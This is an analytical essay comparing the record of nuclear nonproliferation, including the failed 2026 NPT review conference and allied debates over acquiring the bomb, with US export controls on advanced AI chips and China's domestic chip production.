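In 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them during the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

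Kennedy gave the warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he described what could happen. The gap between his figure and the outcome therefore does not measure what the treaty achieved. He may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb or how many could build one.

*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2013 essay by Hymans, argues that many forecasters were wrong to expect other countries to follow after India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the South Asian tests of 1998 and North Korea's tests from 2006. Fewer countries were engaged in suspicious nuclear work in 2013 than ever before. Hymans thinks this is because the bomb is useless for almost all military purposes, so most governments give up little by doing without it.

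He also doubts the common claim that more than 40 countries could build a bomb within a few years. He counts 17 dedicated weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later have succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium.

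Hymans gives the treaty only limited credit for this slowdown. He argues that safeguards and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, and that projects were already failing by then. He mainly blames rulers who interfere with their scientists. He considers China an exception among poor countries. It built its first bomb in nine years because the general in charge put professional expertise ahead of political reliability, although Mao Zedong's hostility to bureaucracy regularly endangered the project.

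Bad management probably explains much of the slowdown, but Hymans may discount outside pressure too much. American officials thought blocked orders had set Pakistan back about two years by 1981, and South Korea's project ended because an ally objected.

The four programmes have also spread through sales. Pakistan's centrifuges reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to American intelligence, North Korea then helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Of those customers, only North Korea has a bomb.

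Pakistan's programme was already two years old when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but India's 1998 tests prompted Pakistan to carry out its own. Other governments may still be waiting to see whether Iran builds a bomb. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow suit as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

### The 2026 review conference

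Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review how it is working and try to agree on a final document. From 27 April to 22 May 2026, diplomats from 130 countries met in New York and failed to agree on one. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

Iran was a major reason the 2026 review conference did not adopt a final text, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Paragraph 15 of the last draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping that sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text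 forward.

An earlier draft of the text mentioned North Korea's weapons programme, but negotiators dropped the paragraph, apparently because Russia objected. The omission angered Japan and South Korea. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. Brazil and South Africa, which had both once kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, later joined four other countries in complaining that the five powers had not been flexible enough.

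Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty's legal duties do not depend on a final document, and no member left after the conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. The third failure mainly shows that members cannot respond together when one of them breaks the rules or comes under attack. Iran's politicians are already debating whether to leave the treaty, and the next conference is not until 2031.

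### Talk of the bomb among American allies

A new departure looks most conceivable in South Korea, which exports nuclear reactors but has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in August 2026 found that 65 percent favoured having nuclear weapons and 30 percent were opposed (Kim, 2026, *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). Support was 78 percent among backers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among those of the governing Democratic Party. A larger survey led by Lauren Sukin of Oxford University put South Korean support at 69 percent (Edaily, 2026, *핵 금기 지지 73%인데 핵 보복도 용인…24개국 여론의 역설*).

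Most South Korean polls since at least 2013 have found similar majorities for building a bomb, but successive governments have stayed in the treaty. Pollsters seldom ask respondents to weigh the consequences, which could include sanctions, the loss of reactor fuel and a dispute with Washington. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans oppose a South Korean bomb, though 58 percent support the country's plan for conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines.

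Elsewhere, officials are mostly discussing American or French weapons. According to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), Japan's government is considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons enter the country in an emergency, but it would keep its long-standing principles against making or possessing them.

Poland wants to join NATO's nuclear sharing, under which some allies host American bombs and train to deliver them. Notes From Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a dispute that began in August when a deputy defence minister ruled out hosting any warheads. In October the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Poland planned to join the American programme and develop talks with France, according to Kommersant (2026). Andrzej Duda, president until 2025,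 went further and told Euronews (2026) that he would like Poland to have nuclear weapons.

The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non proliferation regime* links the debates in Europe, South Korea and Japan to doubts about American protection. The same doubts preceded the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes of the 1970s. Sharing an ally's nuclear weapons may reduce a country's demand for its own, although critics at the review conference questioned whether such sharing complies with the treaty.

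None of these governments has announced a weapons programme so far, but each one's restraint may depend partly on the others'. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a CSIS survey which found that if either Japan or South Korea acquired the bomb, support for getting it could rise rapidly in the other.

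## How far the record applies to AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Writers on AI policy often use nuclear history to predict how these controls will end, although China has far more industry than India, Pakistan, Iran or North Korea had when suppliers refused to sell to them. Some of that history applies to chips, but a bomb takes a fixed amount of uranium, while the value of computing power depends largely on how much a rival has. Chip controls can therefore still matter long after the target country learns to make its own chips.

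### What the United States withholds

Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, trace how the controls grew. Washington first restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it changed the performance limits because companies had found ways around them, and it required licences for sales to 43 more countries that might resell to China. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The rules also cover many foreign products that contain American technology. They apply to foreign-made advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, if the machines contain even a tiny American component.

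A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China by renting time on them in a foreign data centre, an option with no real equivalent for a bomb programme. The United States moved to restrict this on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

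While closing that gap, Washington has reopened another part of the trade. President Trump has allowed sales to China of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, subject to a 25 percent tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* rates the H200 far better for training AI models than any other chip available in China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

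China has not rushed to accept American chips the way India rushed to accept imported uranium. The Chinese government is encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

### What China makes and what it still imports

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and most of its chips are far more powerful. Huawei's output will have the computing power of 0.88 million H100s, and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million, about 25 times as much.

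Those figures compare only two companies. China has other designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and the United States has Google and AMD. A national estimate also shows the United States ahead. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) cites a think tank's finding that the United States accounted for 94 percent of the world's AI chip supply in the first half of 2026 and China for 6 percent.

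Within China, domestic chips are doing much better. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese designs will take 79 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 66 percent the year before. Zhang cites another firm's count, which measures the market differently and still put Nvidia first among suppliers of data-centre AI chips in the first half of the year, with 34 percent to Huawei's 28. In both counts, part of the Chinese gain comes from Nvidia shipping fewer chips, so the rise in market share overstates how fast Chinese production is growing.

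China's AI chips also lag in quality. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

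Huawei's main shortage is memory. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower, more common type of memory that Chinese factories can supply.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or smuggled in during 2025.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in during 2026.
- 240,000 use HBM made in China.

The last figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who had made it.

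The processors themselves are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, would soon have enough capacity that it would no longer limit Huawei's production. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months at the Taiwanese company TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

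SMIC depends on foreign machines. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 percent of China's market for chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024. Most of that equipment was probably for older types of chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it cannot sell them to China. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from old ASML machines. Epoch AI does not expect China to have usable machines of its own until after 2030.

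On the ladder of import dependence, China therefore stands on several rungs at once:

| Item | What China makes | What it still gets from abroad | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training the best models | Some, but weaker and harder to use | Nvidia chips, which companies buy, rent or smuggle | Whole products |
| High-bandwidth memory | Small amounts, growing | A shrinking stockpile and smuggled supplies | Parts |
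| Processors | Large numbers, at SMIC | Most of the factory equipment | Machine tools |
| Ordinary memory | Large numbers | Some of the factory equipment | Machine tools |

The ban on memory clearly limits how many AI chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. In a scenario that Epoch considers implausible, Huawei also smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supply, and its output rises to 11 million. Epoch uses this scenario to show that Huawei would still make only 11 percent as much as Nvidia, but it also implies that foreign memory would multiply Chinese output.

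### Who uses the nuclear precedent

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed the most direct copy of the nuclear rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Under the proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Belfield argues that chips suit this arrangement better than nuclear goods do. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

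Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market supports that part of the argument, since a few sellers can cooperate more easily than many. The part about incentives is weaker. Belfield's condition works like the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule, which India resisted for 16 years until the suppliers exempted it. Access to foreign chips would be a strong inducement for a country that makes none, but a weaker one for China, and it would weaken further as Chinese production grows.

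In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track them to keep them from terrorists and "small pariah states". They do not expect this to stop a rival power. Between the United States and China, they rely on deterrence, since each could sabotage the other's AI projects if the other made a bid for dominance. They also think that rival powers share an interest in keeping advanced AI from terrorists, so China could help enforce the controls.

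That use of the precedent fits the record better. Libya never managed to enrich uranium, but North Korea, another small pariah state, built nuclear weapons.

The Indian analyst Arindam Goswami draws the opposite lesson from the precedent in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a February 2026 study. The study sorts controls by how much of the supply chain the sellers hold and how well they cooperate, and targets by their research ability and access to other partners. India's nuclear programme faced strong, united suppliers and had few partners, but it mastered the technology after decades of expensive work. China has more research capacity and faces suppliers who cooperate less well, so Goswami expects it to reach parity in chips within about a decade.

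The study gives no calculation for that forecast, and the Indian cases support it less than Goswami suggests. India's home-built reactors were small, and its cryogenic rocket engine came many years late. Both were still successes because neither had to match the best in the world. A small reactor can make electricity, and an old type of engine can launch a satellite.

### A closer match from the Cold War

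The United States once tried to hold back another great power with a large scientific establishment. From 1949 until 1994, it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The allies wanted to stay ahead in military technology, which is much closer to the aim of the chip controls than preventing a first bomb. The Soviet Union had its first bomb test in the year CoCom began.

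Lind and Mastanduno collect several estimates of that lead. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and illegal buying had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Officials who ran the controls or wanted stronger ones had a stake in both figures. Still, if stolen technology narrowed the lead that much, the controls had probably helped to preserve it.

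The weakness of the Soviet economy also helped keep the technology gap with the West open. Soviet agents obtained much Western technology, but Soviet factories were bad at using it. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the United States will be so lucky with China, because Chinese companies both obtain restricted technology and build on it. Huawei recovered from sanctions that commentators had called a lethal blow.

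They draw two other warnings from CoCom. Lists of forbidden goods tend to grow, because officials fear blame for leaving something out and politicians want to punish each new offence. Longer lists are harder to enforce, and allies resent them more. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines that made its submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. CoCom's members at least agreed that the Soviet Union was a threat, and they traded little with it. America's partners today are less sure about China and have much more business there to lose.

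### How chips differ from bombs

The technical requirements for a first bomb stay fixed, so Kemp's centrifuge from the 1960s still enriches uranium well enough for a weapon. The requirements for leading AI models keep rising. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, notes that OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, while experts think a single leading model could take millions by 2030. A chip factory that can supply today's needs will fall short if it does not keep growing and improving.

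Some dangerous uses of AI require only a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help a terrorist design a pathogen remains just as useful for that purpose when better models exist elsewhere. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer or weaker chips, so hardware controls become less effective at preventing these uses over time. The nuclear comparison fits these uses more closely, but is if anything too optimistic, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink nearly as fast.

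A small share of the equipment is also less useful with chips than with centrifuges. After the attack of June 2025, one percent of Iran's centrifuges could in theory have finished the material for a bomb in a few weeks, but one percent of a large AI company's chips would not train a leading model in any useful time. Harithas points out that China does not need as much total computing power as the United States, because it could pool its chips so that at least one laboratory matches its American rivals. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster for 100,000 Chinese-made processors, so pooling is already possible at some scale. Harithas expects it to become harder as the number of chips needed for one model rises into the millions.

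Enriched uranium barely deteriorates, so the material Iran had in June 2025 will be just as dangerous in 20 years if nobody finds it. Chips lose their value much faster, even if they keep working, because newer ones do much more. If a country's output of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, its latest year of production makes up 60 percent of everything it has ever made (1 − 1/2.5). At that growth rate, if two countries start with equal stocks and one gets no more chips, the other will have almost 16 times as much computing power after three years (2.5³ = 15.6). Stockpiling before a ban therefore helps for less time than it would with uranium. China's companies built up about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of it to go into chips in 2026.

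China can also retaliate. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the controls to chip-design software and to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese critical minerals. Pakistan also won relief from penalties because Washington needed something from it, but Pakistan could not have caused shortages in American factories.

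Goswami argues that export restrictions become less effective with use. When China limited exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence within five years by developing recycling and substitute materials. Yet in 2025, 15 years after that warning, the United States was still vulnerable enough to give way to Chinese pressure. A buyer can know about a dependence for years without fixing it, which is a reason to doubt that China will quickly overcome all of its own.

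China has made no promises about AI chips. Iran, as a member of the NPT, has to account for its uranium whether it bought its centrifuges or built them, but no treaty limits how many chips a country may make or what it may do with them. No inspectors visit Chinese chip factories. Foreign governments can refuse to sell China an item, but once China makes it at home, they have no agreed right even to count how many it makes.

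### How long a lead can last

A simple calculation shows how a country that makes its own chips can still suffer from being denied foreign ones. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe the United States and China.

Suppose one side makes five times as much computing power a year as the other, and both increase their output 2.5-fold every year. About 1.8 years ago, the leader made as much as the follower makes now (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.76). In two years the follower will have passed the leader's present output, but the leader's output will have grown by the same factor. The follower stays 1.8 years behind as long as both grow at the same rate.

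Now suppose the follower's yearly chip output grows 3.5-fold a year while the leader's still grows 2.5-fold. The gap shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each year (3.5 ÷ 2.5), so the follower closes a fivefold gap in output in about 4.8 years (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.4). Matching the leader's total stock of chips would take somewhat longer.

| Starting gap | Lag if both grow 2.5-fold | Time to close it if the follower grows 3.5-fold |
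|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 25-fold | 3.5 years | 9.6 years |
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 13.7 years |

A first bomb is different because limiting enrichment capacity can only delay it. If a country's enrichment plant has a fifth of the capacity of its rival's, the country needs five years instead of one to produce the same 25 kilograms of enriched uranium. It then has the deterrent it wanted, whatever its rival builds. Controls that kept the plant small have delayed the first bomb by four years, and after that they can only limit how many more follow.

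A chip control that keeps the follower's output at a fifth of the leader's has an effect every year it lasts, even while the follower's industry is booming. Suppliers lose that effect only if the follower grows faster than the leader for long enough, or reaches a level of AI at which having more no longer matters much.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its gap with Nvidia would be nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. The gap would be shrinking by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and at that pace Huawei would not catch up until around 2041. That date is very uncertain, because a new way of making chips could change the rate in either direction. Even in Epoch's very optimistic case for China, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, it would produce less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

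By then the reason for the gap would have changed. In 2026 Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. So the ban on selling memory to China should matter less over time, and the ban on selling it advanced lithography machines should matter more.

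### Do the controls speed China up or hold it back?

CSIS argues that the controls have backfired. China had been trying to replace foreign chips since 2014, had spent an estimated $150 billion of public money, and had aimed to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025. It reached only about 30 percent, largely because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products. The threat of losing those products gave them a reason to buy Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls and 35 percent in 2025. On this view, the controls moved Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers within a few years, after a decade of government planning had failed to do so, and any advantage the United States gained will be short-lived.

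Chinese toolmakers have probably gained for the reason CSIS gives. According to Argentine and Indian officials, unreliable foreign supply similarly spurred Argentina's enrichment plant and India's missiles. But a larger share of the home market does not mean that China's gap with Nvidia has narrowed, and CSIS agrees that the controls have so far limited China's access to the best technology.

Chatham House objects instead that smugglers get around the chip controls and that developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms. DeepSeek had less computing power than American companies but released a strong model that cost far less than theirs. A country may also gain more from spreading good AI through its economy than from having the best model. If so, a lead in chips is worth less than it seems. The argument about algorithms is weaker because American companies can use better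 algorithms too, and run them on more chips.

Supporters of the controls can point to the 25-fold gap and to Chinese developers' continued preference for Nvidia. Harithas best states their aim, which is to keep raising the number of chips a country needs to compete until smuggled and domestic supplies are no longer enough. He also warns that China might get around this by finding a different way to make chips or train AI.

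The two readings are compatible, since a control can reduce how much computing power China has now and also make its industry grow faster. Suppose, for illustration, that controls halve a country's computing power but raise its yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 3-fold. Relative to what it would have had without controls, its computing power then rises by a factor of 1.2 a year, so it catches up in about 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2) and has more after that. The controls were worth imposing if what happens in AI during those four years matters more than what happens later. Someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 should therefore favour them more than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

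Nobody has measured the second effect well. Measuring it requires knowing how fast Chinese production would have grown without the controls, and China was already spending heavily to expand it.

### Which lessons carry over

A country that can make the finished product may still lack one input, as India lacked uranium and Huawei lacks memory. Assessments of whether the chip controls still limit production should therefore look at the scarcest component, which may not be the one that gets the most news coverage.

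Engineers also look for ways to get around controls with unrestricted goods, as Pakistan's did with inverters. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits because it cannot get the machines needed to print finer ones. Epoch AI finds that most of the equipment for bonding the layers together is not controlled. Besi, a leading maker of such equipment, made 45 percent of its sales in China by the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, and stacking large, hot processors is much harder than stacking memory.

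Supplier countries tend to favor other priorities over limiting the spread of a technology. Washington put the Afghan war ahead of penalties on Pakistan, and minerals ahead of some of its chip controls. Chatham House notes that such policy changes also make it harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The controls depend on companies in all three.

A country denied a technology can become a supplier of it. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, with support from Beijing. Huawei has few chips to spare now, since it cannot meet demand at home and recently raised the price of one model by 60 percent. If it gains enough supply to export, American conditions on who may buy AI chips will become much less effective in other countries too, including the poorer and weaker ones where denial has worked best.

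Outsiders also knew less about North Korea as it bought less, and the same is likely to happen with China. Epoch already bases its figures for smuggled memory partly on unexplained revenue at two distributors, and it calls the figures highly speculative.

Most countries able to build a nuclear bomb have not built one. This is the most hopeful part of the nuclear record, but it does not apply to AI chips. A government that feels safe gives up little by not having a bomb. Computing power, however, is useful to banks, hospitals and factories as well as armies, so a Chinese government that felt secure would still want more of it.
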